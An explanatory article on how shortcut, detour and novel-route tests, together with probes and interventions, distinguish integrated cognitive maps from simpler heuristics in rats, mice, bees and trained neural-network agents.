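# Testing whether trained AI agents build integrated world models or piecemeal heuristics

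## What shortcut, detour and novel-route tests are meant to show

In shortcut and detour tests, a researcher lets an animal, a person or an AI system learn the way to a goal, then either opens a more direct path (a shortcut test) or closes the usual one (a detour test). Both are novel-route tests, because the subject has to take a route it hasn't taken before. Starting the subject from an unfamiliar place is another kind of novel-route test. Psychologists devised these tests for rats, most famously in Edward Tolman's mazes of the 1940s. AI researchers now use them too, because a trained agent, like a trained rat, may always reach its goal without having an integrated model of its surroundings.

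Suppose two agents in the same building always get from the front door to the kitchen. The first has stored a list of directions (left at the stairs, second right, straight on), while the second has stored where the stairs, corridors and kitchen lie relative to one another. An observer couldn't tell them apart by watching them walk. If the corridor beyond the stairs is then locked, as in a detour test, the first agent reaches the locked door with no further instruction that applies, while the second goes round by a corridor it may never have used to reach the kitchen. If a new doorway is instead opened from the hall to the kitchen, as in a shortcut test, the second agent goes through it and the first walks the long way as before.

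The list of turns is a heuristic, a rule that works in a limited range of situations without representing the environment as a whole. The second agent has a cognitive map, a representation of places and their relations that it can use to work out routes it has not travelled. More generally, a world model is an internal representation of an environment's states and of how actions change them, which the agent uses to predict or act. It need not be spatial; a chess player who can say what the board would look like after a given move has a world model of the game.

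### Routes, graphs and metric maps

Many kinds of spatial knowledge lie between a list of turns and a full map, and much of the dispute over animals and people is about which kind a successful traveller has. *Non Euclidean navigation* (Warren, 2019) sorts them by how much geometry they preserve. Route knowledge is a chain of recognisable places, each tied to an action. It lets a traveller repeat known paths, but it is ambiguous where two routes cross, because one place is then tied to two different actions. A graph is a network of places and the known connections between them. The London Underground map is a graph that distorts distances badly, but people can still use it to plan journeys they have never made.

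A labelled graph adds a rough length to each connection and a rough angle to each junction. These local estimates need not agree with one another across the whole network. A metric map gives every place a position in one consistent system of distances and directions, so the distance between any two places follows from their positions, whether or not a path joins them.

Writers use "cognitive map" in different senses. Some apply it to any representation of space in an animal's brain, including routes, and in that sense no animal could fail a test for one. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), most investigators require at least several locations on a single coordinate system. The definition above falls between these two and covers graphs as well as metric maps, because both yield new routes.

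The four kinds of knowledge predict different behaviour when the surroundings change.

| Stored knowledge | The usual path closes | A direct path opens |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Turns back, or tries another route it already knows | Ignores it |
| Unlabelled graph | Combines known connections in a new way, with no preference for the shorter of two routes that have equally many junctions | Has no basis for expecting it to be shorter |
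| Labelled graph | Combines known connections and prefers the shorter route | Heads roughly the right way, with errors that build up over each remembered leg |
| Metric map | Prefers the shorter route | Heads from its own position straight to the goal's |

Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, point out that routes, graphs and metric maps form a hierarchy, in which an agent with a metric map also has the graph and the routes. A detour around a locked door therefore shows that the agent has at least a graph, but gives little evidence about whether it has a metric map. Another candidate, the successor representation, is a table of how often an agent can expect to visit each place in the future from each other place, with later visits counting less. It stores neither turns nor coordinates.

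### A shortcut worked in numbers

Suppose an animal has its nest at a point called home. Food A lies 30 m east of home and food B lies 40 m north. The animal has walked from home to each and back, and never between them. Write every place as metres east and metres north of home, so that home is (0, 0), A is (30, 0) and B is (0, 40). The direct trip from A to B is the difference between the two positions:

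B − A = (0 − 30, 40 − 0) = (−30, 40)

The direct route ends 30 m west and 40 m north of where it starts. Its length is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m, and its direction is arctan(30/40), about 37° west of north, or a compass bearing of 323°. The familiar route, back through home, is 70 m long.

To compute this, the animal must have stored the distance and direction from home to both A and B in the same frame, so that "north" means the same thing on both trips. It must also know that it is now at A, and which way north is from there. A list such as "leave by the flat stone, walk until the bush" contains none of this information. An unlabelled graph contains the connections home–A and home–B, so the best route it can provide is the 70 m trip through home.

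A labelled graph does better because it stores the lengths 30 m and 40 m and the right angle between them at home, and the cosine rule turns those into the same 50 m and the same heading. A single shortcut, whether accurate or not, therefore cannot distinguish a labelled graph from a metric map. If the animal misremembers the angle at home as 110°, it will walk about 58 m and stop about 14 m from the food, but a metric map with B in the wrong place could send it to the same spot.

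The difference between a labelled graph and a metric map shows only when several memories bear on one another. If the animal later walks from A to B and registers 60 m, a labelled graph can keep that figure alongside the lengths and angle that imply 50 m, but a metric map has to move at least one place to fit the new distance. Even this may not distinguish the two in a subject that has travelled the area extensively. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* notes that a graph's labels could in theory become so accurate that pointing tasks would no longer tell it from a map. *Metric information in cognitive maps* (Baumann and Mallot, 2023) further complicates the comparison by adding a third candidate, a metric map distorted to fit the inconsistent distances that a labelled graph would hold.

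### What a pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence that an animal has a map only if the rival explanations predict failure. Suppose an animal with a map would choose the right one of eight alleys 80% of the time, and an animal guessing would do so 12.5% of the time. A right choice then multiplies the odds that the animal has a map rather than is guessing by 0.8/0.125, or 6.4. Now suppose the food smells, and an animal following the smell would also choose correctly 80% of the time. A right choice then leaves the odds of a map against smell unchanged, however many animals are tested. A false pass is a pass achieved without the representation the test is meant to detect.

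Warren cites the biologist Bennett (1996) as one of those who have explained animals' apparent shortcuts without a cognitive map. Bennett gave three simpler explanations and argued that no published claim of a cognitive map, in insects, birds, rodents, primates or people, had ruled out all three.

An animal can take a shortcut without using landmarks or knowing the layout if it uses path integration, which means keeping track of its position relative to a starting point by summing its own movements. An animal that has walked from home to A in this way has a vector back to home, (−30, 0). If it also remembers the vector from home to B, (0, 40), it can add the two to get the direct route from A to B, (−30, 40). *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals* (Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats moving along such a vector as a simple form of shortcut-taking, limited to places for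 which the animal has the vector.

The control is to carry the animal from A to a point 20 m further south, at (30, −20), without letting it register the movement. If it relies on the old vector, it will still walk 30 m west and 40 m north, and end 20 m short of the food. If it has a map and recognises where it is, it will walk 30 m west and 60 m north. Migrating birds show both patterns. Jeffery and colleagues report that displaced first-time migrants continue in the same compass direction, while experienced ones change course towards their usual destination.

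Bennett's second explanation is that the animal recognises familiar landmarks from a new angle. If it can see a tall tree beside B from A, for example, it can walk to the tree. To test this, experimenters can hide such landmarks, or secretly move them and see whether the animal's path shifts too. Warren describes a human version that he and his colleagues ran in virtual reality. Participants learned the way from home to a red pole and from home to a blue pole, then had to walk directly from one pole to where they remembered the other being. On a bare plain, their initial headings scattered by 31° and they finished off target by 47% of the straight-line distance. Among a dense scatter of coloured poles, the final error fell to 11%, and many people corrected their course halfway. With seven poles clustered around the target, headings scattered by only 5° and the error was 3%. When the experimenters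 moved that cluster by 9° without telling anyone, people walked to its new position, so the most accurate shortcuts in the experiment were also the ones that least needed a map.

These two controls conflict, because a displaced animal can work out where it is only from something it recognises. If the experimenter removes every landmark, the animal can't use a map even if it has one. The design therefore needs landmarks that identify the starting point, with nothing near the goal visible from there.

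The remaining explanation is that the route was not new. This is hard to exclude with wild animals, because someone would have had to track them beforehand. In a laboratory study, Chrastil and Warren checked for it by placing invisible gates at every decision point of a virtual hedge maze and logging each person's exploration. They counted a test path as familiar if it matched any earlier sequence in either direction. During test trials they also replaced all the objects with identical red blocks, so that nobody could find the target by wandering until it came into view, and between trials they wheeled people to the next start by a roundabout route. AI researchers can check for familiar routes more easily, since they can in principle log every step of training.

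Keeping such a log does not rule out the other explanations. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues argue that artificial agents need to be tested with the same novel starts, novel goals and altered surroundings as animals. Programmers know how a navigation method works if they wrote it by hand, but a deep neural network develops its own method during training. It may have memorised a sequence of steps or come to rely on a background feature its designers thought irrelevant.

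### What a failure is worth

A failure is evidence against a map only if nothing else could have caused it. Failing a test despite having a map is a false failure. The subject may not have noticed the new opening, may not have been hungry, or may have run out of time. It may also have preferred a familiar path. The hierarchy described above makes this likelier than it sounds, because an animal with a perfect map still has its old routes and may follow them out of habit.

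In the studies Warren collects, people asked to point to places they have learned are typically off by 20° to 100°. He accepts that this does not refute the metric-map hypothesis, since a noisy map may still be geometrically consistent, but he objects that if no amount of error would count against the hypothesis, it is unclear what would. He proposes comparing the hypothesis with a rival that predicts a different error, instead of testing it on its own. This seems right, and it applies equally to machines.

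Neural networks can also fail these tests even when they represent the layout well. An open doorway where training always showed a wall is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations in which the network was trained. The part of the network that processes images may produce meaningless output in response, causing the agent to fail. A fairer test would show the agent many open and closed doors during training and leave out only an open door at the tested location.

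### Looking inside a neural network

Researchers can examine a trained network's internals as well as its behaviour. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Training feeds it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) took a twelve-layer image network and trained it further to count black shapes. They used 100 pictures for each count from one to ten and set a quarter of them aside for testing. By the end, the network counted perfectly on both the training and test pictures. An agent that learns by reinforcement has no correct answers to copy, so training instead makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Both procedures adjust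 the weights only to improve results, so a network need not form a map if another arrangement of weights produces the same results.

What would it mean, then, for a map to have formed anyway? The term "world model" still lacks a precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) observes. The most usable proposal for neural networks comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *w* is a real living room, and a camera α turns it into an image. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity, and the second part, f₂, turns that activity into motor commands. The internal activity contains a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, recovers from it a simple description φ of the room, such as the robot's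 place on a floor plan:

g(f₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

This alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add three conditions. The model is learned only if no equally simple function could recover the robot's location directly from the camera image. It is emergent only if the location cannot be recovered from the output either, because otherwise the task itself would have forced the network to represent it. It is causal only if some aspect of the output, such as the direction of travel, depends on it. They also allow for local world models, which hold only in some situations.

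Li and colleagues deliberately leave good behaviour out of these criteria. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They also leave the effects of actions for later work, so a network could meet their definition without being able to predict what a step to the left would do. Reinforcement-learning researchers often mean something stronger by "world model". In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a large network to model its environment, then a small controller that used this model to choose actions, so they knew from the design which part of the system was the model.

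In practice, the function g is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a fact about the world from a network's internal activity. The researcher records the activity at some layer as a list of numbers *a* at many known positions, finds the weights W and offset b that bring Wᵀ*a* + b closest to the true positions, and then tests the formula on positions that weren't used to fit it. If the formula predicts those positions well, position is decodable from the activity. The network itself does not change during this process.

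Decoding a property from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that language networks encode properties of sentences that their task does not require. In controlled synthetic tasks, the networks encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were distributed through the data as random noise. An agent's activity might likewise encode its position as a by-product of the camera input, even if the agent uses something else to steer.

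To find out, researchers use an intervention, which is an edit to a network's internal activity that tests whether behaviour changes as predicted. For example, an artificial agent might take the animal's place at A, with a probe that reads its position as (30, 0). Researchers then edit the activity so that the probe reads (30, −20), but leave the camera image unchanged. If the agent steers by that representation, it should now set off about 27° west of north instead of 37°. If its direction doesn't change, either the network doesn't use the decoded position or the edit missed the activity it does use.

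Huang and Chang's counting network shows that probes and interventions can give conflicting evidence. Their intervention, activation patching, runs the network on two pictures and copies the activity at one location from the first run into the second. In the final layers, probes on the image patches that contained shapes read the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that activity did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same probes did much worse, but copying the activity flipped the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of pictures in a single small network, so their result shows that the mismatch happens but not how often.

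The method used to fit a probe can also affect whether editing along its direction changes the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read the birth years of named people from the language model Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the probed component for one person with its value for another, to see whether the model's stated decade changed accordingly. The ordinary least-squares probe decoded birth year best, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a probe that penalises large weights. But editing along the least-squares direction left the error in the model's answers at 13.7, the same as with no edit, while editing with the penalised probe reduced it to 7.1. Least squares divides a direction's covariance with the target by the direction's own variance, so chance correlations can produce very large weights on directions in which the activity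 hardly varies. The decoding errors were measured on the same examples used to fit the probes, which favours least squares, but this does not affect the finding that its edits failed.

Negative results need the same care. A linear probe that finds nothing may have missed information stored in a non-linear form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. An edit that changes nothing may have missed a second copy of the information, and one that changes behaviour may also have damaged something unrelated. These risks are why work cited in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) calls for interventions that are both complete and selective. Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine a partial world model with miscellaneous heuristics, in which case results could be mixed, with the same agent finding a way around one locked door but not the next.

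## Rats and mice in mazes with new and blocked paths

The best-known shortcut test is the sunburst maze, which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish built for rats in 1946. Many psychologists then thought that a rat in a maze learns a chain of responses, such as turning left at one corner and right at the next. Tolman believed the rat also learns where the food is, and he wanted a maze in which the two theories predicted different choices.

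### The sunburst maze

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews the experiment and the published attempts to repeat it. In the original, 56 female rats learned to cross a round table and enter a short walled alley on its far side. The path then turned left, right and right again, and a long last stretch led to food ahead and to the right of the table. Apart from the alley, the runway was raised and had no walls. The experimenters first released each rat near the food, then moved the start back in stages. Over the third and fourth days, each rat completed five full runs.

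On the fifth day the experimenters took away the food and the old path, closed the far end of the alley, and fixed 18 new paths around the far half of the table, 10° apart. Path 6 ended close to where the food had been. Each rat had six minutes, and its choice counted only when it ran to the end of a path. All the rats tried the old alley first. They then went round the edge of the table, looked into more than one path, and took about three and a half minutes on average to choose.

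Three rats never chose a path. Of the other 53 rats, 19 (36%) took path 6, and nine (17%) took path 1, the furthest to the right. A rat repeating its old response should have taken path 9 or 10, on either side of the closed alley. Only 9.5% of the rats did so, according to the figures in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022).

The scoring may have inflated the count for path 6. The room was too small for the six leftmost paths to be full length, so Tolman and his colleagues excluded them and, if a rat ran down one, recorded its next choice instead. All six pointed away from the food. Even so, random choice among the remaining 12 paths would have put only four or five rats on path 6. The 19 recorded there are far too many for chance, so something was drawing the rats that way.

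The rats could have been heading for a desk lamp, which stood behind the food and shone back down the last stretch of the training path. It was the only light in the room, and a rat could have headed for it without knowing anything about the layout, which is Bennett's landmark explanation. Tolman and his colleagues denied that the rats were merely running towards the light. However, *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018) quotes them as accepting that the food's location "was indicated by the position of the light".

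They gave two arguments against the idea that the rats were simply attracted to the lamp. The lamp's reflector pointed down the old final stretch, so rats in the test never saw the light head-on the way they had in training. And rats drawn to the lamp should have chosen paths 5 and 7 about as often as path 6, but only 4% chose path 5 and 6% chose path 7.

The second argument is a problem for the map explanation too. The new paths looked alike, so a rat with a roughly accurate map should also have strayed onto paths 5 and 7. Kim credits this point to Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, who published the first replication in 1947. Path integration predicts a similar spread, because its errors build up as the rat moves. Tolman's rats were more exact than any of the explanations predict.

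### The replications

Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the maze and the training, except that all 18 of their paths were full length. None of their rats took path 6. Tolman had suggested that the rats that missed the shortcut needed more practice, so the researchers gave some rats nine more training runs, and again none took it. In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until the rats averaged 0.35 errors per run. They arranged the test so that the paths beside the closed one led away from the food, but more than half the rats took those paths.

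| Experiment | Main difference from 1946 | Took the shortcut | Took a path beside the closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946 | – | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, 1947 | All paths full length | 0% | 37.5% |
| The same team, 1947 | Nine more training runs | 0% | 30% |
| Gentry, Brown and Lee, 1948 | Harder training maze | 5% | 52.5% |
| Wilson and Wilson, 2018 | People in virtual reality, no lamp | 5% | 35% |

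Birch and Korn (1958) used the short left-hand paths again, in case they had affected the earlier results. Seven of the 12 rats in the group that Kim compares with Tolman's made a choice, and none of the seven took path 5, 6 or 7.

Duvelle and Grieves count 47 experiments in 13 published studies, including the original. Subjects preferred the shortcut at an above-chance rate in 17% of the experiments, preferred the paths beside the closed one in 32%, and showed no preference in 26%. The 17% is probably too high, because Duvelle and Grieves counted ties between the shortcut and another kind of path as shortcutting, and they suspect that other failures went unpublished.

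The lamp doesn't explain much of this. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan moved it to the other side of the maze in one experiment and used a much brighter bulb in another, but their rats still favoured the paths beside the closed alley. Across the literature, Duvelle and Grieves found that only human subjects chose paths towards a light more often than chance. Wilson and Wilson tested 60 people, 20 in each of three conditions. When the lamp stayed above the goal, four people took path 6, more than took any other path, compared with one person when there was no lamp. When the experimenters moved the lamp to the other side for the test, three people took path 14, which was on that side.

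A learned response to the table, or a liking for walls and shade, seems to explain the rats' choices better than a plan to go round the blockage and rejoin the old path. The psychologist David Olton argued that such a detour would be the sensible response, but when Duvelle and Grieves compared the two paths beside the closed one, they found no preference for the one more likely to meet the old route. Gentry and colleagues also saw untrained rats drift towards the paths beside the closed one.

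Later variations also show how hard it is to rule out simpler explanations when rats pass the test. The paths in the 1946 test were new, so the rats weren't repeating a familiar route, although they could perhaps have followed scent left by earlier rats. They could also have used path integration, because every rat started from its usual place. Ritchie later started rats from the opposite side, and 24 of 42 took the outermost path on the food's side instead of the shortcut. They were probably heading for a brightly lit wall, since rats showed no preference when he left that cue out. Young and colleagues (1967) enclosed the maze so that rats couldn't see out, and the rats still favoured the right-hand paths. The preference disappeared when the team added a left turn to the training route to equalise left and right turns. Some apparent shortcutting may therefore have been just a habit of turning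 right.

Failing the shortcut test doesn't reliably show that a subject lacks a map, either. After the test, Wilson and Wilson asked participants to point to the goal. The people who had seen a fixed lamp took the shortcut most often, but they pointed no more accurately than the others. This suggests that many of those who failed the test knew where the goal was.

Muir and Taube reached a similar result by recording head-direction cells in four rats. Each of these cells is active when the animal faces a particular way. In 16 tests, the rats chose the shortcut first only once, yet the cells' preferred directions had shifted by less than 1° on average since training. The rats apparently hadn't lost their sense of direction, but these cells don't encode where the food is.

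Duvelle and Grieves found no single difference that explained Tolman's result. The differences they considered included the rats' breed and sex, their earlier training in another maze, and the scoring. They see good evidence for cognitive maps elsewhere, but object to training an animal in one maze and testing it in another. A table with 18 unfamiliar paths makes a rat anxious or curious, and either could lead it to ignore what it knows about the food.

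### Tolman and Honzik's two experiments

In an earlier detour experiment, published in 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik tested rats using only familiar paths. The rats had three ways to the food: a straight path, a short loop to one side, and a long loop to the other. The short loop rejoined the straight path partway along, so the two shared their final stretch. The rats learned all three and came to prefer the shorter ones. When the experimenters blocked the first part of the straight path, the rats took the short loop. For the test, the experimenters blocked the shared stretch instead. Most rats backed away from the block and took the long loop without trying the short one first.

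A rat that simply went through the paths in order of preference would have tried the short loop. To skip it, a rat needs to represent that the straight path and the short loop pass through the same place. An unlabelled graph of how the paths connect is enough for this. The experiment therefore requires less geometry than a shortcut test, but path integration can't explain success, because it doesn't show which other paths a block has closed.

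However, sight might explain this result, since the runway was raised and open and a rat back at the fork could perhaps see where the block was. The rats had also run the long loop in training, so only the decision to choose it at that point was new. Duvelle and Grieves mention that Ciancia later criticised the method much as others have criticised the sunburst maze.

Tolman and Honzik's other experiment of 1930 tested latent learning, which is learning that doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. Rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 junctions and no new or blocked paths. Some always found food at the end, some never did, and some found it only from the eleventh day. Until then, the last group entered dead ends about as often as the rats that never found food. The day after they first found food, their errors fell to roughly the level of the rats that had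 always found it.

The rats had evidently learned a good deal while wandering unrewarded. This matters for shortcut tests because a rat that ignores a shortcut may know about it and have no reason to take it. But the result isn't evidence of a map, because a rat that had learned only which way led to a dead end at each junction would have improved just as quickly.

### Rats that needed to see the shortcut first

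In *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, Dudchenko and Grieves (2013) report one success in three experiments, which latent learning may also explain. They adapted a task in which children had worked out how places relate without travelling directly between them. Eight rats learned to reach food by going through four square enclosures joined in a series by alleyways. After 110 training trials, the experimenters blocked this route and opened three new ones. The rats didn't prefer the one that led straight to the food.

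The rats may have been unable to relate the enclosures because they never saw one from another. In the second experiment, Dudchenko and Grieves gave the rats further training on platforms that were visible from one another, but the rats failed again. In the third experiment, the researchers let some of 11 new rats explore the shortcut beforehand without any reward, and only those rats took it in the test.

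Dudchenko and Grieves conclude that rats cannot make a new spatial inference and have to learn a shortcut before they can use it. On this reading, Bennett's first explanation applies to the successful rats, since the path wasn't new to them. A chain of rewarded turns still would not produce their behavior, because they had never found food by that path, but adding an unrewarded connection to a graph would.

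The general conclusion seems too strong for 19 rats. After 110 trials on one route, a rat might keep to old habits whatever it knows. Exploration may also have helped by making the shortcut less frightening rather than by teaching the rats where it led. Letting rats explore the entrance to every new path, but not follow any to the end, could separate these two explanations.

### Mice running for shelter

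Philip Shamash and colleagues startled mice with a sudden noise and watched how they ran to a shelter across the cage (study in *Nature Neuroscience*, summarised in Yirka (2021), *Experiments challenge cognitive-map hypothesis in mice*). At first the mice ran straight there. When the experimenters put a wall in the way, the mice ran along it until they found the end, and on later alarms they ran directly to the wall's edge and round it. After the experimenters removed the wall, the mice kept running to where the edge had been, even once they'd had time to look around.

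Shamash and colleagues took this as evidence that mice memorise intermediate targets instead of using a map. The result shows that mice can head for a remembered target even when a direct path is open. It can't show that they didn't know about that path, because according to Yirka they had been running along it before the wall went up. A frightened animal may do better to repeat an escape that worked than to try another.

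According to the follow-up *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (2023), mice remember the targets as places rather than movements, and the arena's layout determines where a mouse has to be before it will run to one. The mice thus seem to combine a heuristic (go by way of the edge) with some spatial knowledge of when to apply it.

Mice can also avoid a bad direct path without much practice. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* (2022), 12 mice spent about ten minutes exploring an arena where the straight path to the shelter was a dead end and two side paths were open. When startled, they took a side path in 82% of 61 escapes. Other mice, tested with the straight path open, took it 60% of the time. The experiment is similar to Tolman and Honzik's detour test and has the same limitation, since the mice could explore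 the side paths beforehand.

### Mice walking between two food sites

Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite result in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*. They hid food in one of 100 holes in the floor of a round arena 120 cm across. Each mouse walked in from its home cage, which the experimenters could attach to any of four identical entrances a quarter-turn apart. The four sides differed only in the black shapes on the walls.

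Because of this symmetry, experimenters can tell whether a mouse is navigating by landmarks or by self-motion. Suppose a mouse always enters from the south and finds food 70 cm ahead and 30 cm to its left, which is 30 cm west and 10 cm north of the arena's centre. The experimenters then attach the cage at the north entrance. If the mouse relies on the shapes on the walls, it will go to the same hole as before. If it repeats its old path of 70 cm ahead and 30 cm left, it will end up 30 cm east and 10 cm south of the centre, about 63 cm from the real food hole. In an arena with a distinctive shape or only one door, the mouse could use those features to correct itself.

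Xu and colleagues rotated the entrance in this way for three groups of eight trained mice, and all three groups searched at the rotated location. Mice learned as quickly without the shapes on the walls, and could learn even in total darkness. The experimenters washed and turned the floor between trials, so the mice weren't following scent trails. Eight other mice entered from a different side on each trial, so they had to use the shapes, and they never learned where the food was.

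The next test, for shortcuts, used eight mice and no shapes on the walls. Each mouse learned to find food at site A over 18 trials. The experimenters then left A empty and trained the mouse to find food at site B over nine trials, always from the same entrance. Finally, they left both sites empty. Five of the eight mice went to B and from there to A, by paths much more direct than randomised ones. Two went to A first and then B, and one went from B back to the entrance before going to A. When another eight mice did the test from the opposite entrance, they went to the rotated position of B and then to that of A.

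The rotation is good evidence against Bennett's landmark explanation, because a mouse that had recognised something near A would not have gone to the wrong side of the arena.

It is less clear whether the path was new. During their training on B, three of the five successful mice had sometimes checked A and then walked directly to B, though they had never gone from B to A. In their work on people, Chrastil and Warren counted a path as familiar if someone had walked it in either direction. By that standard, only two of the eight mice took a new shortcut.

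Path integration is the largest difficulty, because Xu and colleagues' evidence points to it. A mouse could get from B to A by combining two vectors from the entrance, like the animal with two food sites in the earlier example. Xu and colleagues call this ability a cognitive map, while Bennett would want it ruled out before anyone claimed one. The mice combined two memories into a trip they had not practised, which a stored list of turns can't do. But two positions measured from one entrance are a very small map, and when the entrance moved, the mice behaved as if the whole layout had rotated with it.

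In the public reviews of Xu and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the experiments conclusive and the other found the demonstration convincing. In their final comments, neither mentions the earlier trips between the sites, and both treat path integration as the basis of the map rather than an alternative to it. The reviewers did ask why the mice ignored the landmarks. Xu and colleagues added a paragraph in reply, calling this puzzling because landmarks strongly affect the brain cells involved in navigation. They suggest that little was at stake for the mice, and that the early training may have taught them that the shapes were unnecessary. In *Building a cognitive map through self-motion*, a commentary published with the paper, Krishnan and Cowan (2024) say the finding depends on a fixed relation between the starting point and the goal.

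Task differences may explain much of the contrast with Shamash's mice. A mouse looking for food in Xu's arena could stop to check holes along the way and lost little by being wrong, while Shamash's startled mice had to pick a route at once. Xu and colleagues doubt that their result would hold where an animal has reliable landmarks and must find food quickly while avoiding predators.

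## Honeybees and fruit bats travelling over open country

Honeybees forage over hundreds of metres of open ground and return to the same hive, so researchers can test them on novel routes at a natural scale. Researchers usually catch a bee on its way somewhere, carry it in the dark to another part of its territory, and see where it flies. As with Xu's mice, the main difficulty is path integration, which bees and ants do very well.

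In 1986 the biologist James Gould caught bees that were leaving the hive for a familiar feeder and released them at a different site. A bee that had stored only the direction from hive to feeder should have flown parallel to its usual route and missed the feeder. Gould's bees flew towards it, and he concluded that they had a cognitive map.

Other groups failed to repeat Gould's result or succeeded only where the bees could see prominent landmarks beyond the gap they had to cross. Fred Dyer ran the test in 1991 from low ground, where the familiar skyline was out of sight, and his bees flew the compass course they would have flown from the hive. Gould's bees may therefore have recognised the skyline from a new angle, as in Bennett's landmark explanation. But the low ground may have hidden what Dyer's bees needed to tell where they were, so they could have had a map and still failed the test.

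At that time researchers could record little more than the direction in which a bee disappeared. In work published in 2005, Randolf Menzel's group recorded whole flights using harmonic radar, which follows a tiny transponder attached to the bee. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes the procedure. Bees explored the area for three to six days and then learned to visit a feeder, for example to the east of the hive. The researchers caught the bees at the feeder once their stomachs were full and released them somewhere else, such as north of the feeder.

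The bees first flew west, as if they were still at the feeder. After flying the distance that should have brought them home, they searched in widening loops. Then most of them flew straight to the hive, though some flew to the feeder first. According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, neither the hive nor the feeder was visible from where these straight flights began. Menzel's group argued that the bees had worked out their position on a map and set a course from it.

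### A simulated insect without a map

Cruse and Wehner built a simulated insect to test whether it could do the same with separate memories that never exchange information. They based it on the known behaviour of desert ants and set its memories by hand instead of simulating learning.

The insect has a path integrator that tracks its current vector, which is its position relative to the nest. It also stores a reference vector for each of two food sites, A and B. To reach a site, it subtracts the current vector from that site's reference vector and walks in the direction of the difference until the difference is zero. To go home, it does the same with a reference vector of zero.

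The insect stores landmarks separately. Each of the four trips (nest to A, A to nest, nest to B, B to nest) has three route landmarks, and the insect links each landmark to a compass direction to follow when it is nearby. It does not store the order of the landmarks. It uses other memories to store the views around the nest and each food site.

A small network of "motivation" units controls which memories can influence the insect's direction. The units compete in pairs, so the insect is either outbound or inbound, and looking for either A or B. A landmark learned on the way home from A has no effect on an insect walking out to B. The active memories then compete, and normally one of them sets the direction. Any recognised landmark overrides the path integrator. If the insect recognises no landmark and has no vector left to walk, it makes random turns around the spot.

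The insect can take shortcuts without any additional mechanism. In the earlier example, A is 30 m east of home and B is 40 m north. The insect walks to A and finds no food, so its motivation to visit A falls and its motivation to visit B takes over. Its current vector is (30, 0) and its reference vector for B is (0, 40), so it sets off along (−30, 40), straight towards B. It has never made this trip before, and it doesn't compare the stored positions of A and B. The calculation uses A's position only because the insect has just walked there.

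Cruse and Wehner had to use different assumptions to model the radar-tracked flights. They gave a simulated bee seven landmarks, each associated with a direction home, and moved it from the feeder to a point further north. The bee flew its old vector, searched until it found one of the landmarks, and followed that landmark's direction home. To reproduce the flights of bees that went to the feeder first, they had to assume that the outbound and inbound motivations alternated, and they admit they cannot explain why the outbound motivation would be active.

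The simulation is a false pass, because its builders gave it no way to relate one stored place to another. Cruse and Wehner reserve the term "map" for memories that an animal can use outside the situation in which it acquired them. Under a looser definition, two food vectors would already make a small map, as they did for Xu's mice. To test for the difference, Cruse and Wehner propose catching the insect as it leaves the nest and putting it down at A, with no food there. The simulated insect's current vector is still zero, so it walks 40 m north and ends up 30 m east of B. An animal that recognises A and can subtract one stored position from another walks straight to B.

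### Changing the bees' clocks

Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, tried to rule out the idea that bees fly home by remembering a direction, relative to the sun, for each landmark. Because the sun moves, a bee using such directions has to correct for the time of day with its internal clock, and if its clock is wrong, it should misread all of them. A bee using a map could steer by features on the ground, so a wrong clock wouldn't matter.

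Menzel and his colleagues kept bees under a general anaesthetic for six hours, which delays their internal clock. They then released these bees and a group of untreated ones in a flat field where the skyline rose no more than 2° above the horizon, about the limit of what a bee can see. The 13 untreated bees set off at an average bearing of 322° and the 24 treated bees at 24°, a difference of 62°. Both groups then searched and turned for home. Of the treated bees, 19 (79%) reached the hive, compared with 11 (85%) of the untreated ones, and the treated bees' homeward flights were not significantly longer.

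An error of 62° should have been obvious. A bee that started 400 m from the hive and flew its home vector that far off course would end up about 410 m from the hive. If it instead took a new direction from each familiar landmark it met, with the same error each time, it would spiral in to the hive along a route about twice as long as the direct one.

The samples were small, however. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis that the treatment had no effect on homing predicted the data 3.54 times as well as one that allowed effects of any size up to devastating. It predicted the data only 1.05 times as well as the hypothesis that the treatment reduced homing success by at most 20%. The experiment is therefore evidence against a collapse in homing, but it provides little evidence for or against a modest decline.

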